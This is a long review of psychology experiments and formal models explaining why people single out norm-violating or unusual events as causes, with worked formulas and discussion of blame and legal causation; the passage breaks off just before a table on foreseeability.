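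In the last of four experiments in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools*, Kominsky and Phillips (2019) compared stories about a person acting immorally with stories about an object malfunctioning. Participants responded to both in much the same way. David Rose has objected to this kind of evidence, arguing that verbs can make an object in a written story sound like an agent. For example, a reader told that a wire "ended up touching" a battery may half-imagine that the wire misbehaved.

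Showing people the events instead of describing them reduces that risk. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) showed people physical events, and Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, did the same but stopped the video before the outcome. In their clips, two balls collide and one heads through a forked tube towards a goal. A paddle either moves or stays still. Viewers then completed the sentence "____ will cause the ball to reach the goal" by choosing the collision, the paddle, the tube or some other event.

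In the first three experiments, with 275, 359 and 365 people, the researchers announced a rule before each clip, for example that the balls were not supposed to collide. People more often chose the factor that broke the rule as the cause. In the second experiment, the odds of choosing a factor were roughly six to fourteen times higher when it broke the rule, depending on the clip.

These figures probably overstate what people would do unprompted, because every participant saw clips under both kinds of rule, answered a question about the rule, and then read a reminder of it.

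The fourth experiment avoids most of this problem, because each of its 211 participants saw only one version and nobody told them a rule. Half watched five clips in which the balls never collided, and half watched five in which the paddle always moved to block the ball. Everyone then saw a clip in which the balls collided and the paddle stayed still, so the same clip was unusual in a different way for each group. People again tended to pick the factor that differed from the earlier clips.

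Henne and colleagues also told half the participants that the balls were just objects and the other half that people controlled them, and gave the balls faces in the second version. This changed how intentional the collision seemed but had no statistically significant effect on what people chose as the cause. The sample was rather small for ruling out a moderate difference, and the test of whether the norm mattered more in one version came fairly close to significance (p = .09). People also rated the paddle's failure to move as more intentional when it was unusual, so they still treated the paddle as an agent to some extent.

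The prospective result matters for forecasting harm because forecasters, like these viewers, see the possible causes in place before the outcome happens. Suppose a chemical spill would require both a technician skipping a check and a single-walled storage tank, and single-walled tanks are standard. Reviewers asked what will cause a spill would probably name the skipped check, although a second wall would prevent the spill just as well. They might then focus on supervising technicians even if a double-walled tank would cost less.

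The experiments measured which cause people chose, not how likely they thought the outcome was, so they don't show that norms distort estimates of risk. But they suggest that "How likely is harm if this goes ahead?" and "Will this action cause harm?" are different questions. People's answers to the second may depend on whether the action is forbidden or unusual, even when that doesn't change its effect on the outcome. An AI evaluator that learned from such answers would learn about norms as well as consequences.

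### Does it matter who acted last?

Timing also mattered in the third video experiment. When Henne and colleagues swapped the order of the collision and the paddle's movement, people more often chose whichever came last. Some earlier studies had found a preference for the first event, and others for the last.

In 1997 Barbara Spellman proposed that people pick as the cause the event that most raises the probability of the outcome. *The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a family's fish, which dies if it gets too much food. The mother feeds it in the morning, the children in the afternoon and the father in the evening. No feeding causes the next, and the last one makes death certain, so the theory predicts that people will name the father. It predicts that they will name the first push in a row of dominoes, because that push already determines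 what will happen.

Reuter and colleagues then compared how timing and rule-breaking affect causal judgments. Alice and Zoe work in different rooms, and if both are logged in to the company's computer at once, it sends an empty e-mail to an address that doesn't exist. Nobody knows this. The researchers wrote 18 versions, varying who logged in first, whether Zoe broke a company policy, and whether the result was neutral, good or bad. Each participant read one version. Of the 2,022 participants, 1,283 answered the causal question by choosing Alice, Zoe, both, neither or "not sure".

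When the result was neutral and no rule was broken, 81.5% of participants said that both women caused the e-mail if they had logged in together. When one logged in half an hour after the other, 39.5% said both did, and 43.9% named only the later one. Both women had done the same thing and the outcome needed both of them, so many participants singled out the later one because of timing alone.

Breaking the policy had a stronger effect. When the women logged in together and Zoe was not permitted to, 80.4% named Zoe alone. When Zoe logged in first, which favoured naming Alice, 62.7% still named Zoe and only 14.7% named Alice. The fall from 80.4% to 62.7% had a p-value of .007, above the .0036 threshold the researchers set to account for making 14 comparisons, so it would be risky to rely on the exact size of the fall. Most people named the rule-breaker even when someone else acted last, although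 the policy existed only to keep a person free to answer the phone.

A bad outcome changed people's answers in a way the norm effect would not predict. When neither woman had broken a rule and they logged in together, 11.1% of participants said neither of them caused the outcome when it was an empty e-mail, compared with 43.2% when it was the loss of customer information. A good outcome made no such difference. People seem reluctant to name a cause of something bad when everyone involved has behaved properly. For judgments of harm, this reluctance may matter as much as the tendency to name rule-breakers as the cause, because much harm occurs without anyone breaking a rule.

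### When unusual behaviour counts for less

The evidence on statistical norms is less clear when the unusual thing is a person's behaviour. Julia Driver had suggested that people single out rule-breakers because rule-breaking is unusual. Knobe and Fraser wrote the pen story to test this, so they made the professors in it take pens regularly. The result counts against Driver's suggestion as a full explanation, but it leaves open whether unusual behaviour has an effect of its own.

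In 2009 Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby changed the story so that assistants rarely take pens, and predicted that people would give the assistant a higher rating, but people did not. When Roxborough and Cumby compared their results with Knobe and Fraser's, they found a difference in the ratings of the professor, which they took as evidence that statistical norms matter. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, were unpersuaded because Roxborough and Cumby had not predicted this difference, and it came from comparing students in two countries, with only 18 participants in one of the samples.

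Sytsma and colleagues pointed out that an act can be unusual for the kind of person doing it, as when a professor smokes during seminar breaks and few other professors do. It can also be unusual for that individual, as when someone who hardly ever smokes lights a cigarette. They then ran six studies with versions of the pen story.

What other people usually do had no detectable effect on causal ratings. In the first study (151 participants), the ratings didn't depend on whether professors or assistants in general took pens. The rule about who may take pens could have hidden an effect, so the second study (183 participants) removed the rule. The ratings still didn't depend on what was usual for the group.

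The person's own habits did matter, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. People were more likely to say that someone caused the shortage if he regularly took pens than if he rarely did. In the third study (216 participants), the effect of habit outweighed that of the prohibition. The professor received a lower causal rating than the assistant when he rarely took pens and wasn't allowed to, while the assistant often took them and was allowed to. The effect of habit also appeared in a fourth study (167 participants), which left out the rule.

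Sytsma and colleagues had predicted this because they think people use causal language about agents largely to say who is responsible. On their view, a habitual jaywalker is more to blame for causing an accident than someone who jaywalks once, because the habit made an accident more likely. What others do should make little difference, because "everybody was doing it" explains a person's act without excusing it.

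The effect of habit may have a simpler explanation. The professor and the assistant take their pens in the morning and the problem arises later in the day, so readers could have assumed that a habitual taker came back for more. Sytsma and colleagues rewrote the story to deal with this, and habit still raised the ratings among 198 new participants. In their last study, 760 people read one of 16 versions that combined both kinds of information about both characters. Habit again raised the ratings, and what others do had no effect. The rewriting doesn't entirely settle the matter, because readers may still have assumed that someone who is always taking pens had been running down the supply for weeks. His habit would then have contributed to the shortage in the ordinary sense.

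That could also be why these results differ from those with the dice and the balls. Earlier rolls don't affect whether a double six comes up, and the collisions in the earlier clips don't affect the ball in the last one. But a person's past behaviour can add to the problem, and it also tells readers what sort of person he is. All six studies, though, used versions of one story, in which the act is a minor nuisance that gets worse with repetition, so they don't show that a person's unusual acts generally count for less.

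These results still fit poorly with the idea that people place every event on a single scale of normality, with rare and forbidden events both towards the abnormal end. If they did, an act that is rare for the person should have been rated higher as a cause in the pen case, but it was rated lower. Mr Jones's family, by contrast, thought first about his departure from routine. Perhaps people first imagine what would have happened without the unusual act, but do not always call it the cause. Konuk and colleagues (2026) still list normality and the causal rule of the situation as the two main influences on causal selection. The evidence for normality's influence is strong when the abnormal event breaks a rule or happens by chance. When the event is something a person seldom does, a theory also has to explain what people infer from that person's record, both about the outcome and about him.

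## What calculation could produce these judgments?

A theory of causal selection has to produce three patterns. In both-needed cases, people rate an event as more of a cause when it breaks a norm, and as less of a cause when the other event breaks one. In either-suffices cases, the other event breaking a norm makes almost no difference. Icard and colleagues found that none of the existing formulas for the strength of a cause produced all three patterns. Spellman's proposal, that people pick the event that most raises the probability of the outcome, gets the both-needed cases right. But when one person is enough to set off the motion detector, it predicts that Suzy will seem more of a cause if Billy breaks the rules, when in fact her rating hardly changed.

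Two newer formulas come closer. Both assume that people imagine ways the situation could have gone, and imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. The formulas differ in what people then do with those possibilities.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues proposed the necessity-sufficiency model. To judge whether an event caused an outcome, a person takes these steps:

1. Imagine a version of the situation in which the event either happens or doesn't. The more normal the event, the more often people imagine it happening.
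2. If the event is absent from the imagined version, test whether it was necessary. Keep everything else as it actually was, and ask whether the outcome would have failed to occur.
3. If the event is present, test whether it was sufficient. Let the other events vary, again according to how normal they are, and ask whether the outcome still occurs.
4. Repeat this many times. The event's score is the share of tests it passes.

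The tests for necessity and sufficiency are designed to treat background circumstances differently. People don't seem to mind if an event was necessary only because of accidental circumstances, but they give it less credit as a cause if it was sufficient only because of them.

Let p be how often people imagine event A happening, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let q be the same for event B. Both events actually happened. The score for A is:

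score = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

In a both-needed case, the outcome never occurs without A, so A's necessity is 1. With A present, the outcome occurs only if B is present too, so A's sufficiency is q. A therefore scores (1 − p) + pq. In an either-suffices case, B was present and would have produced the outcome without A, so A's necessity is 0. A is also enough by itself, so its sufficiency is 1, and A scores p.

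Suppose Suzy is allowed in the room and Billy isn't, so people imagine Billy entering with probability p = 0.1 and Suzy with probability q = 0.9. If the detector needs two people, Billy scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and Suzy scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If one person is enough, Billy scores 0.1 and Suzy scores 0.9.

The both-needed score can also be written as 1 − p(1 − q). It rises when A becomes less normal, which is the norm effect, and falls when B becomes less normal, which is supersession. The either-suffices score doesn't include q, so Billy's violation shouldn't change Suzy's rating.

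Icard and colleagues assume that p depends on rules as well as frequencies, so p and q are not ordinary probabilities. In the pen case, professors take pens all the time, but the rule against it is supposed to make people imagine Professor Smith leaving them alone. Icard and colleagues don't specify how rules and frequencies combine, so nobody can calculate p for a story about rules, and experiments with such stories mostly test whether ratings rise or fall. They also did not test whether people draw samples in their heads. The formula could describe the ratings correctly even if people arrive at them in some other way.

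### Deflation

If A's score is p when either person suffices, then breaking a norm should make a person seem less of a cause. As far as Icard and colleagues knew, nobody had considered this prediction. When people imagine Billy staying away, as he should have, the alarm still goes off because Suzy is there. They seldom imagine him entering, so they seldom notice that his entering alone would have set it off.

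The two experiments described earlier tested this, one on rules with 426 people and one on rare events with 370. The table gives participants' average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the person or event caused the outcome.

| Stories | Structure | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Both-needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Rules | Either-suffices | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Rare events | Both-needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
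| Rare events | Either-suffices | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Deflation appeared in both experiments and was about equally strong across the four stories in each. The effect was moderate (d of about 0.47 for rules and 0.42 for rare events). It is hard to reconcile with the view that people call wrongdoers causes because they want to blame them, since here the wrongdoer gets the lower rating.

The preference for the most recent event reverses in the same way. Quillien and Lucas point out in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* that when either of two events would have been enough to cause the outcome, people tend to favour the earlier one. This makes sense if people find it easier to imagine recent events going differently, so that recency has the same effect as abnormality.

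The necessity-sufficiency model predicts the sizes of these effects less well. Suppose Suzy's normality is 0.9 and Billy's falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when he breaks the rule. The formula then raises his both-needed score only from 0.91 to 0.99, but lowers his either-suffices score from 0.9 to 0.1. Deflation should therefore be much larger than the norm effect, but in the stories about rules it was less than half the size. Icard and colleagues claimed only to predict the directions of the effects, and people may not use a rating scale evenly. The fit also improves if Suzy's normality is closer to 0.5, but it's hard to see why people would imagine her staying away that often when she was supposed to be there.

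### Correlation across imagined possibilities

Tadeg Quillien proposed a different calculation in 2020, in which people imagine many versions of the situation and judge how closely the candidate cause and the outcome go together across them. In simple cases, this is their correlation. When a third factor influences both, the model requires a more elaborate measure of how much changing the cause would change the outcome.

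The forest fire shows why this might be sensible to compute. Most imaginable forests contain oxygen and are not on fire, so knowing that oxygen is present barely helps you judge whether there is a fire. Lightning is much more strongly correlated with fire, so someone who wants to predict or prevent the next fire should pay attention to lightning.

The formula for a both-needed case takes a few lines to derive. Suppose A and B occur independently, with chances p and q, so the outcome occurs with chance pq. The correlation is the covariance of A and the outcome divided by the product of their standard deviations. A and the outcome occur together with chance pq, and if they were unrelated they would do so with chance p × pq, so the covariance is pq(1 − p). The variances are p(1 − p) for A and pq(1 − pq) for the outcome. Dividing and simplifying gives:

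correlation = √[q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)]

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, Billy scores about 0.94 and Suzy about 0.10. When either cause is sufficient, the same method gives √[p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)], and Billy scores about 0.10 and Suzy about 0.94. So this model also predicts the norm effect, supersession and deflation.

Quillien and Lucas add that people imagine possibilities close to what actually happened. Suppose Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins because both are coloured. If most of the balls in each box are black, her most likely result was two black balls, but that seems an odd alternative to think of first. In the model, people copy each event from the actual situation with probability s and otherwise draw it again at random. If one ball in ten is green, Alice drew it, and s is 0.5, then people imagine her drawing green 55% of the time. Quillien and Lucas borrowed this copying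 process from a 2015 model of how people answer "what if" questions. A value of s = 0.73 best fitted their own experiments.

The table applies both models to the example, treating A as the abnormal event (0.1) and B as the normal one (0.9).

| Structure | Event | Necessity-sufficiency | Correlation, s = 0 | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | A | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | B | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
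| Either-suffices | A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| | B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

The correlation formula better predicts the size of the effects. If Suzy's normality is 0.9 and s is 0, making Billy abnormal raises his both-needed score from 0.69 to 0.94 and lowers his either-suffices score from 0.30 to 0.10. The rise is larger than the drop, as it was in the ratings.

Neither formula covers the case of the early and late fires. Quillien and Lucas set such cases aside because they think people rule out the late fire before ranking causes.

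### Where the models disagree

With only two causes, the models usually predict effects in the same direction, so most older experiments can't show which model is better. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed several large sets of ratings, including those Morris and colleagues collected with the two-box game, and found that both models fitted them well.

The effect-size and necessity-sufficiency models do differ when there are two causes and either suffices. In that case, the effect-size model predicts that a person will seem more of a cause when the other party is abnormal. With s at 0, Suzy's score should rise from 0.30 to 0.94 when Billy breaks the rule, and with s at 0.73 it should still triple. Suzy's actual rating in the motion-detector story stayed almost the same, as the necessity-sufficiency model predicts. Spellman's formula makes the same wrong prediction as the effect-size model. Morris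 and colleagues did find the rise in their game, but it was weak and came mostly from rounds in which the second ball was certain to be the right colour.

Quillien and Lucas then designed games with more causes, for which the necessity-sufficiency score and the correlation predict different judgments. In the first, a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls but needed only three, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity-sufficiency score then depends only on normality and sufficiency, and it is higher for the likely draws. The correlation is higher for the unlikely draws, because a typical player gets both of the likely coloured balls and wins only by also getting one of the unlikely ones. The 37 participants gave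 the unlikely draws an average rating of 6.45 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the likely draws 5.35.

In the second game, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and needs two coloured balls to win. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 are coloured. When all three drawn balls were coloured, people rated the draw from the urn with 10 coloured balls highest (6.52) and the draw from the urn with 19 lowest (5.12). The effect-size model predicts the highest rating for the urn with 10, because in most imagined rounds the urn with 19 yields a coloured ball, the urn with 1 doesn't, and the draw from the urn with 10 determines whether the player wins. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts the highest rating for the urn with 19.

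In another version, the player drew a black ball from the fullest urn and won with the other two. People now rated the draw from the emptiest urn (7.65) above the draw from the middle one (6.36). The rules and odds were the same, so people must have used what happened in that round. The effect-size model with s = 0 can't explain the change, because it ignores what happened.

The third game instead favored the necessity-sufficiency model. A player needed one orange ball and one purple ball, and could get the purple one from either of two urns. Both models ranked the draws correctly within each round, but the necessity-sufficiency model also got the comparisons between rounds right. Its predictions correlated at .98 with the average ratings, compared with .80 for the effect-size model. These correlations are based on only five averages, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks.

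The last game works like pinball. A flipper at the top sends a ball left or right to one of two lower flippers, which directs it either into a bucket or off the screen. The player wins in every clip, and 357 people rated how much they agreed that this was because the top flipper sent the ball the way it did. They agreed much more when the unused lower flipper was pointing away from its bucket (7.11) than when it was pointing towards it (4.95), as both models predict. Only the effect-size model predicts that the direction the unused flipper usually points will also affect ratings. It did, although the difference was tiny (6.10 against 5.91).

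Icard and colleagues had left the definition of sufficiency open, so Quillien and Lucas had to choose one to test the rival model. The version they tested failed in three of the four games, including two where it ranked the draws in the wrong order. Another version might do better.

### When both parties break a norm

The best evidence for the necessity-sufficiency model comes from *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022). The study used stories in which the outcome required both people's actions, and either person, or both, could break a norm. In one story, Sam and Brook each take one of a library's two copies of a new book, either borrowing it properly or slipping it into his bag.

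In the necessity-sufficiency model, Brook's behaviour affects Sam's score only through the sufficiency test, which people apply less often when Sam has broken a rule. So Brook's theft should lower Sam's rating less if Sam also stole. Suppose borrowing has a normality of 0.7 and stealing 0.3. Brook's theft then lowers Sam's score by 0.28 if Sam borrowed his copy and by 0.12 if he stole it. The correlation formula with s = 0 gives a fall of about 0.30 in both cases. With s = 0.73, the falls are 0.18 and 0.16, which differ in the right direction but only slightly.

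Gill and colleagues registered the prediction in advance and tested it on 1,000 people with stories about moral rules, and on 3,000 with stories about machine parts and organs that work or malfunction. In the moral stories, the other party's violation lowered the rating by 0.88 points when the first party had behaved well and by 0.43 when he hadn't. In the malfunction stories, the corresponding drops were 1.49 and 0.92. The second study excluded another 2,060 people for failing a check question or sharing an IP address, so its sample was fairly selective.

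The effect-size model can still produce this pattern with some normality values. Gill and colleagues tried 1,944 combinations of these values. The effect-size model predicted the right direction in 47% of them, and the necessity-sufficiency model did so in all of them. But the combinations that work well for the effect-size model assign different values to the two parties, and it isn't obvious why readers would think of Sam's borrowing as less normal than Brook's.

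The necessity-sufficiency model predicts the same interaction for rare events, but there the evidence is against it. Gill and colleagues looked for the interaction in nearly 5,000 ratings from the game with two boxes and did not find it. They suggest that people who see explicit odds may treat the task as a math puzzle instead of judging as they normally would. It is also possible that rules and odds affect people's judgments in different ways, in which case a single number for normality is the wrong starting point for both models.

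I lean towards the second explanation, because a difference between kinds of norm also shows up within Gill and colleagues' own results.

In the stories about malfunctions, a part's rating changed by about 1.3 points when that part failed and about 1.2 points when the other part failed. In the moral stories, Sam's rating changed by about 2.5 points when he committed a violation, roughly four times as much as when Brook did. Neither formula explains this difference, since both treat a theft and a faulty wire as the same kind of abnormality. The difference would make sense if readers' disapproval of Sam also affected his rating, separately from the abnormality of what he did.

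### How well do the models fit one person?

All these comparisons average judgments over many people. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues instead collected 56 judgments from each of 47 students, enough to fit a model to each student separately (*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, 2026). The students learned that, in mice, hormone A usually produces hormone B, and either B or hormone C usually produces hormone D. They then estimated probabilities, answered "what if" questions about particular mice, and rated how much one hormone's presence or absence was due to another.

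Every model in the study used the correlation measure for the causal ratings, so the results can't be used to support it over necessity and sufficiency. The models differed in how people imagine possibilities. In one, people mix the actual situation with the general odds in a fixed proportion, as Quillien and Lucas assume. In another, people start from the actual situation and make small random changes to it, but soon stop, so the possibilities they imagine stay close to it. The two models fitted the data almost equally well.

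For the causal ratings, these two models' predictions correlated at about .95 with the averages but only .73 with a typical student's answers. The models also made some consistent mistakes. For example, when a mouse had all four hormones, students gave A, the most distant cause, more credit for D than the models predicted.

The students varied widely in how much attention they paid to the actual mouse. The median value of s was 0.26, far below the 0.73 from the urn games, and a model that ignores the actual mouse best described about a fifth of the students. The value of s clearly varies from person to person and may also depend on the task, so it is probably not a fixed feature of how people think.

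### Do children judge causes in the same way?

If adults' ratings come from a basic way of thinking about causes, children might show the same pattern early on. An earlier study found that five-year-olds blame a hedgehog who takes pens against the rules rather than a bear who is allowed to take them. But the outcome in that story is bad, so the children could have just matched a bad outcome with a naughty character.

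Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (2025), tested 96 children aged five to seven and 179 adults without using rules or characters. Participants saw objects that worked reliably or unreliably. In the first experiment, the objects were stars that sometimes spun when switched on. A big music box played only if both of its stars spun, and a small one played if either did. Participants saw either both stars spin and the music play, or both stars fail and the box stay silent, and then chose which star was the reason. The structure reverses when the outcome is silence, because one failed star is enough to silence the big box, while the small box is silent only if both fail.

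Adults behaved as both models predict. They chose the less expected event 78% of the time when both events were needed, and the more expected one 79% of the time when either was enough. Of the 32 children, 31 chose the more expected event, whatever the structure. To check whether children just preferred predictable objects, a second experiment replaced the star that always worked and the one that never did, and 30 of 32 children still chose the more expected event.

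Neither formula can produce this result, because each always gives the less normal event the higher score when both events are needed. The children may instead have matched the star to the outcome, choosing the usually successful star when the music played and the usually unsuccessful one when it didn't.

In the third experiment, fans pushed balls that could knock another ball into a goal, so children could see how the causes worked. When both events were needed, 43% of children now chose the less expected one, compared with 6% when either was enough. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that seeing the mechanism helped children imagine what else could have happened. That fits the idea that adults' judgments depend on imagined alternatives, but the support is weak because the experiment had only 32 children and the result when both events were needed was no different from chance. Across the experiments,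 more than half of the children first answered "both" and chose one object only when the experimenter pressed them.

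## Is the effect of norms a mistake?

The necessity-sufficiency and correlation models both imply that someone who names the rule-breaker as the cause is reasoning sensibly, because she is focusing on the event that could most easily have gone differently. But someone who dislikes the rule-breaker and wants to blame him for the outcome could give the same rating. The difference matters to anyone who trains an AI evaluator on human verdicts. It also matters in court, because lay juries decide questions of causation in Britain and the United States, and judges there often hold that "cause" has its everyday meaning.

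### Four explanations

*Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) sorts the main explanations of the norm effect into four groups and illustrates the effect with a story about a collision. Mark is rollerblading along a footpath behind Lauren when a cat leaps out of the bushes. Lauren steps aside into his path, and he can't stop in time. Most people given this story say the cat caused the collision. If the story includes a rule against rollerblading on the path, most say Mark caused it.

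As in the pen story, the counterfactual explanation is that the rule leads people to imagine Mark staying off the path, which would have prevented the collision.

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think the effect comes from an ambiguous question. "Did Mark cause the accident?" can mean "Did his skating help bring it about?" or "Is he accountable for it?", and a broken rule makes people more likely to interpret it the second way. On this accountability explanation, norms change how people interpret "cause" without changing how they understand the collision.

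Justin Sytsma and his colleagues hold that responsibility is part of what "cause" ordinarily means when people apply it to a person. On their view, the word isn't ambiguous, and someone who calls Mark the cause is using it correctly. If this explanation is right, only things that properly bear on responsibility should affect the rating. These include what Mark knew, what he wanted and how well he skates, but not his gender or general character.

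The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that when people see someone misbehave, they often want to blame him first and then exaggerate what he caused to justify the blame. On this blame explanation, "cause" is a purely descriptive word and the effect of norms is a bias.

| Explanation | Is the norm effect an error? | Would a rule unrelated to the harm matter? | Would a faulty wire show the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
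| Counterfactual | No | No, because obeying it would have changed nothing | Yes |
| Accountability | No, people are answering a different question | It could | No |
| Responsibility | No | Only if readers infer something relevant from it, such as carelessness | Only if people think of the wire as a kind of agent |
| Blame | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column favours the counterfactual explanation, since people pick out the wire that was not supposed to touch the battery and the dice roll that was unlikely to succeed. The video experiments by Henne and colleagues also count against the blame explanation, because viewers singled out the rule-breaking event before there was any outcome to blame anyone for. But these results do not settle what happens when a person breaks a rule and somebody gets hurt, because people could judge wires and dice by imagining alternatives and still let disapproval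 affect their judgment of a person.

### Does the effect depend on the question?

If the accountability explanation is right, the effect should fade when the question is clearly not about accountability. Samland and Waldmann found that people's answers depended much less on the broken rule when the question was unambiguously about causal contribution, or when it named the mechanism that produced the outcome instead of the person. In the pen story, people could take "Did Professor Smith cause the problem?" to mean "Should he be held accountable for it?" Asking "Did the removal of this pen help to empty the desk?" would rule out that reading.

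The blame explanation has trouble accounting for this. If people exaggerate what Smith did to justify blaming him, they should also exaggerate it when asked about the pen. The counterfactual explanation accounts for it more easily, because on that view norms influence which cause people select but not their beliefs about what depended on what. Someone asked whether one pen's removal contributed isn't selecting a cause, so they can say yes about every pen. For the same reason, the counterfactual explanation fits the finding by Danks and colleagues that moral considerations don't affect some types of causal thinking.

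But rewording the question doesn't always remove the effect. It persisted when Clarke and colleagues asked about "one of the causes" of a collision. Defenders of the accountability explanation can answer that "one of the causes" may still mean "one of the people at fault". That is possible, but the explanation is hard to test if they can call the new wording ambiguous whenever the effect persists.

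### Breaking a rule without knowing it

Samland and Waldmann also found that people did not judge someone who unknowingly broke a norm to be more of a cause than someone who followed it. They took this as evidence against the counterfactual explanation. The person breaks the norm whether or not she knows about it, so on that explanation people should imagine her following it just as readily in both cases.

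Kominsky and Phillips replied that people less readily imagine what a person could have done differently when she didn't know she was breaking a norm. Their participants rated these alternatives as less relevant to consider, and the relevance ratings closely tracked the causal ratings.

In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips then asked how far the pattern extends. Broken norms affect many judgments besides causal ones, including whether a person acted freely, acted intentionally or is happy. In one story, a captain throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm. People say he was forced to do it when the cargo is his wife's art collection, but they agree much less when he knows that illegal passengers are hiding in the boxes. Kirfel and Phillips added a version in which the captain doesn't know the passengers are there.

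They did the same for 29 effects from 12 published studies and analysed answers from about 2,780 people, each of whom read three stories. Eighteen of the 29 effects replicated, including five of the nine on causation. Among those 18, the average effect of a norm violation was large when the person in the story knew about it (d = 1.25) and much smaller when the person didn't (d = 0.44).

So ignorance weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The averages cover all six kinds of judgment, so the second is not an estimate for causation alone. The fall is probably slightly exaggerated, because Kirfel and Phillips kept only the effects that were statistically significant when the violation was deliberate. That rule favours stories in which chance had raised the first number. But chance could hardly explain a fall this large.

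Kirfel and Phillips cite a similar finding by Kirfel and Lagnado that people judged someone more of a cause for doing something unusual only if she knew it would lead to the outcome.

None of this separates the four explanations very well. A person who doesn't know that she is breaking a rule is usually less to blame, less responsible and less accountable, so three of the explanations predict the result without adjustment. The counterfactual explanation can accommodate it if an act counts as abnormal only when the person knew of the norm. Kirfel and Phillips have some evidence for this, since their participants were also less inclined to consider what an ignorant person could have done differently. But if this adjustment means that an act is abnormal because of whatever makes people disapprove of it, the counterfactual explanation no longer differs much from its rivals.

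Sytsma tested which comes first, thinking about alternative possibilities or morally evaluating the act. His results suggest that thinking about alternatives affects causal ratings mainly through people's moral evaluation. If so, imagining alternatives is part of how people assess the person's conduct, rather than a separate and morally neutral step.

### The speeding driver

To show that the norm effect is a bias, a researcher needs a detail that makes people disapprove of a person but shouldn't affect their judgment of what he caused. Alicke tried this in 1992 with a story about a man who is speeding home and collides with another car. Some participants read that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he wanted to hide a vial of cocaine from them. The speed and the crash were the same, but participants rated the man as more of a cause of the crash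 when he was hiding cocaine.

Sytsma repeated the study and found that readers also thought the two men differed in how well they drove. Güver and Kneer explain that this saves the responsibility explanation, because driving ability is relevant to responsibility for a crash. Readers may have guessed at the driving from the cocaine. That guess might be unfair, but a causal judgment based on it is not the kind of distortion Alicke had in mind.

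The exchange shows how hard it is to run a clean test. Readers fill in what a short story leaves out, and they may infer something about how the person behaved from a detail that the experimenter considers irrelevant.

### Rules that had nothing to do with the harm

Güver and Kneer tried to avoid the problem by using rules that have no connection to the outcome. They ran five experiments and analysed answers from 2,688 people in the United States. They preregistered all five, posting their plans and their grounds for excluding participants before collecting the data.

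The first experiment used a story based on a real criminal case. Mark is smoking at a music festival. Lauren, who runs the stage effects, fires coloured powder over the crowd, and neither she nor anyone in the crowd knows that it can burn. The powder reaches Mark's cigarette and ignites, injuring several people. Participants read one of four versions:

- In the first, the story doesn't mention any rule.
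- In the second, the festival forbids smoking. This rule is relevant to the harm.
- In the third, the festival forbids people to go topless, and Mark comes in his underwear. The rule is reasonable but unrelated to the fire.
- In the fourth, the organisers want to break a world record and ask everyone to wear a green cap. Mark agrees, changes his mind, and the attempt fails. Güver and Kneer call this a silly norm.

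The 195 participants who passed the checks rated how much they agreed that "Mark caused the injuries". As expected, the relevant rule had a large effect compared with the version without a rule. The dress code and the green cap also raised the ratings, with effects of 0.63 and 0.45, although neither could have prevented the fire. The cigarette would have lit the powder whatever Mark was wearing.

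Güver and Kneer then asked a new group of 287 people to read two versions on the same page and rate the man in each. One version has no rule, and in the other a man called John breaks one of the three rules. A third experiment repeated both designs with a story from a German court case. Mark leaves trash bags outside his building, sparks from a construction crew's saw set them alight, and the fire spreads and injures several tenants. The relevant rule forbids storing things near entrances. The unrelated rule requires blue bags, and Mark's are grey. The silly rule requires a special sailor's knot.

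The table gives the effect of each rule on causal ratings, as Cohen's d.

| Rule broken | Festival, one version | Festival, side by side | Trash bags, one version | Trash bags, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Unrelated | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Silly | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

When people saw both festival stories together, the dress code and the cap made no detectable difference. More than 70% gave the two men identical causal ratings in the dress-code comparison, and more than 80% in the cap comparison. In the trash story, the sailor's knot no longer mattered, but the colour of the bags still had a statistically significant effect, which came from about a quarter of the participants.

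The side-by-side figures use the within-subjects form of d, which can make a gap look larger, so the effect may have fallen by more than the drop from 1.01 to 0.70. This does not affect the figures near zero.

### Could Mark have seen it coming?

Güver and Kneer asked readers whether Mark knew that the injuries would happen and whether he wanted them. Hardly anyone thought so, and neither answer explained the effect of the rules on causal ratings. But these are odd questions to ask about an accident, so a defender of the responsibility explanation would ask what else readers inferred about Mark. A more natural inference is that he was careless, and carelessness depends largely on whether he could have foreseen the harm.

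The fourth and fifth experiments tested foreseeability with 960 and 680 people respectively. One reused the trash bag story, and the other used a new story in which a frightened hiker tumbles down a hill into the path of a bullet that Mark has just fired at a shooting range. The relevant rule was that the range was closed. The unrelated rule required protective gloves and glasses, and the silly one banned snacks and drinks.

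Half of the participants read the whole story before rating whether Mark could reasonably have foreseen injuries. The other half rated this before anything had gone wrong in the story, then read the ending and gave their causal ratings. The split tested for hindsight bias, people's tendency to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened. The table shows the effect of each rule on foreseeability.

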